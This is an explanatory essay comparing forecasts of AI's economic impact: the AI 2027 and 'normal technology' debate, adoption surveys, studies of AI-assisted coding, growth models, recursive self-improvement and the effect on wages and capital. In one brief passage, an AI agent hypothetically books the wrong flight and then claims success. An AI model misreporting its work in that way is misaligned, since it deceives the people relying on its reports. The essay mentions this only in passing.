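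Kokotajlo offers this as a rough analogy. His team worked harder on estimating how much AI could speed up AI research, partly by asking researchers how much they would slow down with less computing power, and settled on a factor of 25. They did no similar analysis for rocketry or plumbing. The wartime comparison also makes the estimate look more plausible than it should, because American manufacturers in 1941 already knew how to make aircraft and had people to make them, while a fully automated economy would need machines that nobody has yet built.

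Narayanan replied that a faster surgeon doesn't make a hospital much faster, because so much else has to happen around the operation. Kokotajlo answered that superintelligent AI in charge of the whole organisation could find ways around a bottleneck. But people would have to decide to put AI in charge, and Narayanan thinks democracies can and should refuse. Much of their disagreement about speed is therefore about politics. Kokotajlo predicts that AI companies will use the threat from China to get the permissions they want, while Narayanan expects the public to resist.

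Even without a race between states, commercial incentives could drive rapid adoption. AI works around the clock and often costs less than an employee. Tawil notes that top lawyers can bill more than $1,000 an hour, which gives clients and firms a strong reason to use AI wherever they can. If established firms hesitate, new competitors may not, a view Amodei shares.

### What the two groups agree on

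In July 2025 Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, attended a two-day workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The participants looked for a strong disagreement about the near future and found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who also attended, then drafted a joint statement, which Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Larsen and his colleague Eli Lifland revised until it represented their views. Asterisk published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

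In the statement, *strong AGI* means AI that can learn, adapt to new situations, work autonomously and coordinate with other AIs at least as well as top humans. It can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

Until strong AGI exists, both groups expect AI to behave like a normal technology. When it automates a task, the people who did it can usually move to another. When it automates part of AI research, some other part limits the pace, so progress speeds up but not dramatically. Industries hand over work gradually, as they come to trust the systems and build the infrastructure to use them.

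Both groups thought that AI might beat human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. But neither would be very surprised if AI at the end of 2029 still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient time, but would not accidentally book a flight to London and then claim success. Both groups agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that people would still be doing most jobs at the start of that year.

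The two groups also agreed on much about policy. Nobody has solved *alignment*, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend, so they think organisations should treat every system as possibly misaligned and keep it away from critical infrastructure. They want developers to accept independent audits and governments to watch for rapid progress that companies keep secret. They also want AI to spread through the economy, partly because using it reveals its strengths and weaknesses.

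Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the AI 2027 team that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the result would not be normal at all. People could no longer escape automation by switching tasks, because AI would be better at switching too. The AI 2027 team adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier, if it matches top people at most jobs long before it matches them at every job.

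People still disagree about whether anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI depends on a system's environment as well as its design, and that developing it would require a long feedback loop with the real world. On this view, an AI bank manager would have to learn from years of work in banks, which would give it only as much responsibility as it had already earned. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. AI 2027 forecasts that progress will accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research inside the companies. Its authors' median dates for strong AGI at the time were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

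Narayanan and Kapoor agree with AI 2027 about both capability and adoption over the next few years. They disagree about how the most advanced capabilities will come about, and therefore about the order of events. Narayanan and Kapoor think widespread use has to come first because it provides the experience from which strong AGI could develop. In AI 2027, strong AGI comes first and then speeds up use. The AI 2027 forecast also differs from that of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, who typically expected modest growth even with rapid AI progress.

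The joint statement covers only strong AGI that has been "deployed", meaning that society has already put it to use, which leaves some disagreement about how quickly that would happen. When the podcast's hosts asked, Narayanan confirmed that he thought even superintelligence would not transform the economy very fast. His view is consistent with the statement only because the statement is limited to deployed AGI. If a company announced strong AGI tomorrow, he could accept the claim and still expect hospitals, banks and governments to limit what the system was allowed to do.

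One part of the statement already looks too cautious. Both groups expected AI not to work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI, but by November 2026 leading models could reportedly finish test tasks that take a person a week. Groups that disagree about the distant future can still make the same mistake about the next few years, so their agreement is not strong evidence that a forecast is right.

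### How widely organisations use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they use AI. The share that said yes rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026, based on figures from *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026). If the share kept rising by four percentage points every eight months, it would reach half of firms in early 2031. If it followed an S-curve through the same two points, it would do so in late 2029. Two points are too few to choose between these projections. The survey may also count a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements the same as a bank that has automated its lending.

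In McKinsey's annual survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The survey received 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June, 36% of them from the larger organisations, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Together, these figures suggest that about 28% of all respondents were scaling agents in at least one part of their organisation. But the share for any single business function was much lower, with IT the highest at 12% and manufacturing at 3%. Most organisations that are scaling agents therefore seem to be doing so in only one or two functions.

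ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises* reports that 37% of respondents to McKinsey's survey saw some effect on earnings from AI, the same share as the year before. These are managers' own judgements, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so the lack of an increase is more persuasive than the 37% figure itself.

Adoption has been much faster among programmers. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 129,134 projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, for traces of coding agents. It estimated that 15.85–22.60% had adopted one, although such agents had been available for only a few months. The adopters included established organisations as well as new projects. Nobody needs a licence to write software, and a developer can undo a bad change, so most other professions will probably move more slowly.

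### From more code to more software

Even a firm that adopts AI quickly may get much less out of it than its individual workers do. The best long-running study of one company is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told his engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. He measured productivity in *pull requests*, proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

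The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among developers at the company whose use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and some methods give much smaller estimates.

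The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the extra pull requests were not just the same work split into smaller pieces. At most a fifth of the gain came from developers working on more days of the month. But the benefit depended heavily on the age of the project. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022. In older ones the estimate was 12%, which could be due to chance, and banks and government offices tend to have a lot of old code. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI, and its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what a typical firm should expect.

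The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only by half. Reviewers could not keep up, so the company gave much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Given the higher volume, this implies that about nine times as many changes went without human review as before. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes than before, which counts against a sudden drop in quality, but the data would not reveal problems that take years to appear.

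*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work through to the finished product. The researchers combined public records for more than 100,000 GitHub developers with data on when each began using AI tools. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may use it privately. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

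| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

An increase of 180% in commits thus became an increase of 30% in releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a production function in which AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes. Their estimate of the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 0.25. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows what that means:

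Y = (½C^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is finished output, C is the amount of code, H is human effort on everything else, and σ is the elasticity. Y, C and H all start at 1. With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3, and raising C to 2.8 increases Y by only 24%. Unlimited code would increase it by no more than 26%. With σ = 1, raising C to 2.8 would increase Y by 67%. But if C rose to 2.8 and AI also made the human stages 50% more productive, Y would rise by 80% even with σ = 0.25. Speeding up review and testing a little can therefore raise output more than any amount of extra code.

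Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four large app marketplaces they examined, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. They can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or people need time to discover them. Their data also exclude software that companies write for their own use.

### Why both sides can claim the evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI often speeds up a step that was not the bottleneck. They can point to a company with unlimited AI budgets and full support from management that needed ten months to double one measure of activity and made little headway in its older code. They can also point to GitHub as a whole, where most of the gain disappeared before the software reached anyone.

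A defender of AI 2027 can reply that it never predicted rapid change at this stage, and can also point to the trend. In the GitHub study, autocomplete raised releases by 10%, and the agents that came next added another 20%. When human reviewers became the bottleneck, the company automated most of the reviewing within months rather than waiting decades for its institutions to adapt. Both studies' data also predate GPT-6 Astra and the other strong models of late 2026.

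Both groups predicted slow adoption before strong AGI, so more of it should not change either group's mind. It would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view if hospitals and banks with old systems and strict legal duties came to rely on AI agents within two or three years. The reviewing figures already count slightly against their view, because it relies on ordinary organisations to keep people in control, and managers with a target to meet let almost a third of changes through without a human reviewer. AI 2027 would lose support if AI took over nearly all the research at a leading company and progress there hardly accelerated. It would also lose support if AI came to outperform the best people at everything, with governments eager to use it, and most firms still took 20 years to hand over their work.

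## From use to economic growth: feedback and bottlenecks

If firms eventually hand over every task AI can do well, output might rise once and then go back to growing at about 2% a year, or it might grow faster every year. An economist's forecast depends on how they weigh feedback against bottlenecks.

Feedback is possible because a country can invest in more machines but not in more adult workers. If AI systems and robots can do workers' jobs, the country can invest part of its output in more chips and robots, which produce more output to invest. AI may also speed up research, so that each new machine is better than the last.

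Bottlenecks are the tasks that stay slow. The economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls them weak links. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones argues that growth will not accelerate until AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links.

### How one fixed input limits output

Economists often describe a whole economy with the same kind of production function that Demirer and colleagues applied to software:

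Y = (½M^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, M is automated input, H is human input and σ is again the elasticity of substitution. M and H both start at 1, so Y is 1 too. Suppose M rises to 100 while H stays at 1.

- If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and Y = 1 / (½ × 0.01 + ½) = 1.98.
- If σ is 2, ρ is ½, and Y = (½ × 10 + ½)² = 30.25.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output when M = 100 | Output when M = 10,000 |
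|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30.25 | 2,550 |

If the elasticity is 0.5, output can never more than double, however many machines the economy adds, but if it is 1 or more, output has no ceiling. Economists who agree about what AI can do may therefore disagree sharply about growth if they use different elasticities.

The data don't show which elasticity is right. In the Anthropic Institute working paper *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. They trace that value to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. All these estimates come from economies in which people did most of the work.

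### When no human-only task remains

The ceiling exists because human input is fixed. Suppose machines can also do the human half of the work, and one unit of machine input does as much as one unit of human input. The economy now has 101 units of input, 100 automated and one human, and can put 50.5 into each half of the work. Output is 50.5 at any elasticity, because both inputs have risen in the same proportion. Doubling the machines again would almost double output.

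At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in machines does not quite double output, but then automating the remaining human work multiplies output by about 25. Growth statistics from a partly automated economy might therefore be little help in predicting how much full automation would raise output.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models that they revised in 2025, find that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate in almost any standard model. In the simplest version, technology doesn't improve at all and the stock of machines grows at this rate:

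growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per machine − share of machines that wear out

Full automation removes the ceiling on growth, but growth is fast only if machines are cheap compared with what they produce. Consider an economy that reinvests 40% of its output and loses 10% of its machines to wear each year. If a machine produces its own cost in a year, growth is 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 = 30% a year. If it produces only 30% of its cost, growth is 2%, which is about normal. If research keeps making machines more productive, the growth rate rises over time.

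Land and raw materials could still limit growth, since nobody can make more land. Trammell and Korinek estimate that about 5% of income goes to natural resources. If technology improves by 1% a year and the population is constant, their formula gives long-run growth of about 1.5% before automation and 20% afterwards. If the resource share were 20%, growth after automation would be only 5%. The formula also assumes that resources and machines can replace each other fairly easily. If they can't, landowners receive a rising share of income and growth eventually stalls. Trammell and Korinek don't expect a hard limit soon, partly because people use less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface.

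### Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) set the threshold for explosive growth at the usual 30% a year. They measure growth from the highest previous level of world output, so recovery from a disaster doesn't count. They give three reasons to expect explosive growth once AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks.

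One reason growth could accelerate is that research adds to the returns from investment. If doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output, and the larger economy also produces more discoveries, output more than doubles. Research gets harder as knowledge advances, but Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would still accelerate as long as a 1% increase in all physical inputs raised output by more than about 0.68%.

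They also argue that the number of AI workers could grow very fast even without new discoveries. In a model with no technological progress, growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (share of output reinvested)^(10/7)

If the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second, hardware matching it would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, and the economy would need to reinvest 20% of its output, which is an ordinary rate. If the brain performs 10^16 calculations a second, each AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would need to reinvest all of its output. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold underestimate would delay the result by roughly eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies. It also assumes that AI will need about as much computation as a brain, and there is little evidence for or against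 this.

Their third argument allows for bottlenecks that never go away. When machines take over some tasks, the people who did them can move to the tasks that remain, which raises the ceiling. If machines are practically unlimited and people move freely, the most that output can rise is

increase in output = (1 / share of tasks left to people)^(1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks left to people | Increase if σ = 1/3 | Increase if σ = 0.5 |
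|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 25% | 8 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 32 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 89 times | 400 times |

Even strong bottlenecks thus allow a very large one-off gain in output, and the growth rate depends on how long the gain takes. An eightfold increase over about eight years averages 30% a year, while a hundredfold increase over 50 years averages less than 10%. Most of the gain comes when few tasks are left to automate. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating the first tenth of all tasks raises output by 23%, while reducing the share of tasks humans do from 20% to 10% quadruples it.

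This argument is weaker than the table suggests. A displaced programmer can't quickly become a surgeon, and the supply of chips is limited. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an elasticity of one third pessimistic, because studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the United States give 0.45–0.87. But replacing labour with capital differs from replacing one task with another. Korinek and colleagues report that economists who inferred the elasticity between tasks from the same kind of evidence assumed a value below 0.5.

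Erdil and Besiroglu then assess nine objections. They think five are unlikely to prevent explosive growth: regulation, shortages of inputs such as land and energy, slow automation of the hardest tasks, difficulty in making AI do what people want, and official statistics that miss the growth. They rate the other four as very unlikely to prevent it: unexpectedly difficult research, a preference for goods and services made by people, the lack of any acceleration after earlier inventions, and the limits of physics.

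Their treatment of regulation is the least convincing. They expect governments to control AI about as imperfectly as they control nuclear weapons, because the gains from using it would be so large. As evidence, they cite England's largely failed attempts between the 1780s and 1840s to stop machines and skilled workers from leaving the country. The episode shows how hard it is for a country to keep a technology to itself, but it is weaker evidence on whether a country can refuse to use one in its own hospitals and courts, as Narayanan expects democracies to do.

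Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AGI arrives this century, and they regard odds below 20% as unreasonably low. The odds can be near even although each of the nine objections looks weak. If the objections were independent, each would need only about a 7% chance of being right to give even odds that at least one of them was. They note that the objections are not independent, because very capable AI would probably find ways around several bottlenecks at once.

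### Why other models predict much less

Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add at most 0.66% to productivity over ten years depends mainly on how much work AI takes over, and his calculation includes no feedback. This is a reasonable approximation for a decade in which AI helps with a modest amount of office work. His result doesn't contradict Erdil and Besiroglu's, because they ask what would happen if AI could do nearly everything.

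The model by Korinek and colleagues covers much of the range between them. In their modest scenario, American GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, an effect only slightly larger than Acemoglu's. In their substantial scenario, AI can help with 30% of tasks, firms use it for 40% of that work, and it cuts the cost of each task by about a third. Productivity rises by about 3%, but GDP rises by 8.3% because firms also invest in more equipment. This gap is a reason not to compare Acemoglu's figure directly with GDP forecasts.

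In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% in that year. All three scenarios use an elasticity of 0.5. Their results differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it saves, and how far it replaces workers instead of assisting them. None includes rapid progress in robotics.

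Research adds little even in the extreme scenario. In the model, a country spends a share of its GDP on research, so it does more research as it gets richer. But the extra research takes decades to have its full effect, and by 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues say their figures for this effect are probably too low, since the model leaves out some of the ways research could speed up automation. Korinek also co-wrote the survey that found dramatic growth under full automation. That finding is consistent with the model's results because it describes an economy with no human-only tasks, while the model's results cover only the next four years.

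### Two forecasters with much the same model

Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil debated their forecasts in a 2025 podcast for Epoch AI, where both worked before founding Mechanize with Besiroglu. Barnett said he was roughly the most optimistic forecaster there and Erdil the most cautious. They each estimated when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Barnett's median was 10 to 15 years away, and Erdil's was about 35.

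Barnett and Erdil both expected most of AI's economic value to come from doing ordinary work across the economy, and neither was persuaded by Amodei's picture of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Barnett pointed out that biology researchers earn only a small share of all pay. Erdil argued that mathematics is one input to a process with perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks, so automating it would not by itself produce a flood of new technology.

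Their dates differed mainly because they disagreed about AI itself. Erdil thought growth depended on skills that nearly everyone has, such as adapting a plan when something goes wrong. Evolution has had a long time to refine these skills, which may make them harder to reproduce than chess or mathematics. AI had improved greatly at mathematics in five years, but he saw no comparable trend in its ability to act sensibly over a long task. For example, Anthropic's Claude had learned from online guides how to play a Pokémon game, yet needed about 72 hours to get out of one cave.

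Barnett agreed that these skills were important and difficult, so this argument explains only part of the gap. Their initial forecasts also differed. Before he studied AI, Erdil would have put growth of 30% a year about 200 years away, while Barnett would have expected it late this century. Both had since moved their dates earlier. Barnett asked whether Erdil should adopt the shorter forecast, since a person who keeps revising in one direction can predict the next revision. Erdil replied that he had not changed his mind often enough to show a bias.

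Even if AI matched people at everything and was cheap to run, Barnett was only 70–80% sure that economic growth would exceed 30% a year. This doubt alone makes his median date for such growth later than his median date for the AI. If he is 75% sure, the chance of such growth reaches 50% only when the chance that the AI exists reaches about two-thirds (0.75 × 0.67 ≈ 0.5). His median for sufficiently capable AI was 10 to 15 years away, and his median for 30% growth was 20 years or slightly more.

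Some of Erdil's evidence has changed since the debate, and by his own standards he has reason to bring his date forward. He said he had learned more from AI companies' revenue than from test scores, because revenue had grown faster than he expected. In 2023 he thought the leading laboratories might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year within a decade. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was already running at more than $40 billion a year. METR's time horizons now also show a trend in longer tasks, although its tests are tidier than most jobs.

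### Whether research can accelerate itself

AI could automate research long before it automates nursing or construction. Trammell and Korinek find that the effect on growth would then be much less certain. They use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that 1% more research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about a third of a percent. If machines do the research, that gain makes the economy richer and funds a third of a percent more research, which raises technology by another ninth of a percent. Each round is smaller than the last and the total gain comes to half a percent, so growth speeds up but doesn't explode.

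Some fields have much better returns. In semiconductors, 1% more research has been associated with roughly 5% more progress, and estimates for AI software are also above 1%, so each round of improvement in these fields could be larger than the last. But chipmakers also benefited from discoveries in other industries, so the semiconductor figure may overstate the effect of their own research. Even with low returns, automation could cause a temporary surge. If an AI researcher needed only as much computation as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million of them, roughly the number of human researchers in the world.

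Competition might also hold research back. A company invests in a new product because it expects to profit until somebody makes a better one. If AI lets rivals improve on the product within weeks, the investment may not be worthwhile. Trammell and Korinek cite one model in which partly automating research slows growth for this reason.

AI companies are the best place to look for the feedback loop because they use their product to help make its next version. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic said Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings. Both figures describe Claude's share of the work and don't show how much faster research advances as a result.

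In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure the whole feedback loop. They ask whether progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. Fully automating research would not guarantee this, because the difficulty of making discoveries might grow faster than the ability of AI researchers.

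The loop has three steps, and its strength is the product of the three effects:

strength = progress per unit of research × extra research per gain in capability × capability gained per unit of progress

Progress in algorithmic efficiency accelerates by itself if the strength of the feedback is greater than 1. Higher efficiency means a developer needs less computing power to reach a given level of capability.

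- For progress per unit of research, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Other studies suggest that research staff and chips also roughly triple, so the ratio is about 1.
- For capability gained per unit of progress, Cunningham and colleagues used Epoch AI's data on models' computing power and their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They got about 6.5.
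- The remaining effect would have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. In other words, each additional point on the index must make research about 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that last effect directly. As a rough substitute, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The true figure may be lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain, and engineering is only part of research.

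The conclusion is less certain than those numbers imply. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate by Ho that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of development are counted. Using that figure instead of a tripling lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself if the engineers were right. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate an improvement of 2.5 times a year, which raises the threshold to 18%.

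METR's later investigation of Anthropic gives a better measure of the gain. Staff reported a twelvefold gain. If that built up over 16 points, it would just reach the 15% a point that the loop needs to sustain itself. But METR estimates only a doubling for research as a whole, which implies about 4% a point. Both percentages are averages, and the newest models may contribute more per point than earlier ones. If the whole doubling came from the last four points, the gain per point would be above the threshold.

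Faster research speeds up AI progress by a smaller proportion, because part of that progress comes from buying more chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware improves by a factor of 1.5, investment in it grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year. If algorithms improved twice as fast, they would become nine times as efficient in a year, and effective computing power would grow by a factor of about 34. On the logarithmic scale forecasters use for such trends, that is only 45% faster.

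*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that progress can be rapid without a self-sustaining loop, and that a loop can become self-sustaining before any acceleration is visible. A group of companies that share improvements can have such a loop even when no single company does.

Bottlenecks could stop the loop after it starts. AI researchers need computing power to run experiments, and some algorithms work well only in very large models. AI may also be good at improving only part of the training process. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Overall efficiency then rises by a factor of 1.98, as output did in the economy with an elasticity of 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues call this limited acceleration a growth spurt.

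They think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in narrow capabilities whose results a computer can check, such as software, mathematics and algorithm optimisation. An AI system could improve very quickly at designing its successor while improving only slowly at work for which nobody has the right data. The strongest predictions about mathematics and coding could then come true within a few years with little effect on economic growth. But the faster research might also produce a system that learns new jobs from very few examples, and progress would then spread to the rest of the economy.

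## Wages, ownership and who shares in the gains

Average pay depends on how much an economy produces and on how much of that goes to its workers:

average pay = output per worker × labour share

People who agree about growth can still expect very different pay, because pay also depends on the share of output that goes to workers. If output per worker doubles while the labour share halves, average pay stays the same. Something similar happens in the most dramatic of the Anthropic economists' scenarios for 2030.

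### Restrepo's model: pay tied to computing power

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, works out what would happen to pay if AI could do every job. He assumes that AGI exists, meaning that people know how to do any kind of work with enough computing power, including physical work done through machines. He also assumes that computing power grows without limit. Some jobs might still need so much of it that nobody would bother to automate them.

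In his model, *bottleneck work* has to expand for the economy to keep growing, while *supplementary work* does not. Food and energy production, science, logistics and defence are probably bottlenecks. Crafts, hospitality, design and, he suggests, academic economics may be supplementary.

Firms eventually automate all the bottleneck work. Suppose that only people ran power stations. Machines would expand the rest of the economy, but the number of people is fixed, so electricity would become scarcer and dearer until it was worth using computing power to run the stations too. After that, firms can always replace a worker with some amount of computing power. If all work is bottleneck work, the result is

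output = A × (Q + H)

wage = A × c

Q is the supply of computing power, H is the amount needed to replace all the workers, A is what one unit of computing power produces, and c is the number of units needed to replace one worker in the most demanding task that worker can do. If a unit produces $2 of output an hour and replacing a bookkeeper takes 10 units, an employer will pay the bookkeeper up to $20 an hour, because hiring the bookkeeper frees those 10 units to do something else.

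Supplementary work can stay human, but it pays less than this limit. If it paid more, firms would automate it.

The labour share is H / (Q + H), which approaches zero as Q grows. In the following example, replacing all the workers would take 60 units of computing power, the economy starts with 40, and each unit produces one unit of output. Computing power grows by 20% a year and nothing else changes.

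| | Start | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income from computing power | 40 | 248 | 1,534 | 9,495 |
| Total wages | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Output | 100 | 308 | 1,594 | 9,555 |
| Labour share | 60% | 19.5% | 3.8% | 0.6% |

Nobody's wages fall, and growth rises from 8% a year towards 20%. But almost all of the new income goes to the owners of computing power.

The real economy is a long way from this point. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at somewhere between 10^15 and 10^18. On these estimates, eight billion brains have between 8,000 and 8 million times the capacity of today's computers. If computing capacity tripled every year, it would catch up in roughly 8 to 15 years.

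### Whether workers would be poorer

Restrepo finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. Some of them could, in principle, move to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. In a competitive market, their work outside the zone would be worth at least that much, because otherwise moving there would raise total output. This holds for total wages, so people with particular skills could still earn less.

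The argument also requires labour and computing power to be the only scarce inputs. But the people in the zone would have to outbid data centres for land and energy. As a rough calculation, suppose natural resources earn a constant 5% of income, the estimate Trammell and Korinek use, and the combined supply of labour and computing power rises a hundredfold. Pay per worker then falls by about 21%, while landowners' income rises 79-fold. If resources earn 20% of income, pay falls by 60%. Better technology could reverse these losses, and Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

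Scarce resources also help explain why Amodei, who thinks cheap AI could push wages very low, is more worried than Restrepo. Restrepo measures pay by what it can buy, and if AI makes labour cheap, it also makes most goods cheap. Someone on a tiny wage might still afford plenty of software and manufactured goods, but not a home on land that a data centre could use.

The effect on workers also depends on how much computing power is available on the path to AGI. If it is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks, but if it is plentiful, firms can automate a job as soon as AI can do it. People doing the last tasks that AI can't do earn more for a while, then suddenly lose that premium. Building data centres quickly could therefore make the change more abrupt for workers.

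### Could people keep some work for themselves?

In the interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the two economists what would remain scarce after AGI. Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, suggested the "relational sector", meaning goods and services that people value partly because a human is involved. Humans are scarce, so their involvement could become more valuable as other things become cheap.

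If people always spent a fifth of their income on human company and performance, the labour share would never fall below a fifth and pay would rise with the economy. Patel doubts that the sector could be that large. Audiences may want to watch a human ballerina, but there is no reason to involve people when machines build factories and do research. Also, if a small group owns most of the computing power and reinvests most of its income, it will spend only a small share of that income on human company and performance.

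Restrepo doubts that the preference for people is as strong as it seems. He imagines an AI system that matches the best therapists, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is always available. A patient who mainly wants to feel better might well choose it over a human. His argument is weaker when a human is part of what the customer is buying, as with the ballerina, because extra computing power can't turn a machine into a human. His conclusion about the labour share depends on how much spending goes to services like the ballerina's, which nobody can yet measure.

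Others rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In Semafor's *Debatable*, Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that comparative advantage won't disappear as AI improves, because people will move to other work. Restrepo agrees that people may go on working, but the principle doesn't guarantee them a good wage. When a small country trades with a huge one, the huge one may make both of the goods they trade, and its costs then set the price. In his model the huge country is the AI economy, so its costs limit what people can earn.

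More efficient AI does not necessarily lower the limit on wages. If every job needs a third as much computing power as before, each unit of computing power also produces three times as much, and wages stay the same. A worker loses when AI gets better at that worker's job faster than at other jobs.

Bourne also expects new industries to appear. New kinds of work can raise pay only while AI can't do them, and Amodei doubts that would last long.

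### Capital after AGI

Rudolf Laine, a writer on the economics of AGI, argues that money will matter more after AGI, though others who expect AGI sometimes say it won't matter. Talent is hard to buy today because talented people are rare, hard to identify and often unwilling to work just for money. Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin had much more funding than Elon Musk's SpaceX for most of its history and still fell far behind. With AGI, anyone with enough chips could copy the best AI worker thousands of times.

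Laine does not think most people would necessarily be poor. He calculates that if the wealth of American billionaires doubled 16 times, 1% of it could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. Sixteen doublings would take about 116 years at 10% growth a year, but he has in mind an economy that might double within months. He worries mainly that people without capital would lose their influence and their chance to rise. Founders, scientists and writers have often started with little money and changed the world through their work. If AI did that work better, the people who were rich when AGI arrived could stay on top permanently.

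Laine and Luke Drago developed this into an essay series, *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). It is named after the "resource curse", the tendency of some governments that live on oil revenue to neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine fear that states and companies living on AI revenue would have just as little reason to invest in people. Norway is an exception that shares its oil wealth widely, but it was already a democracy with an educated workforce when it found oil. Laine's best case is a richer and more unequal Norway in which nothing much changes.

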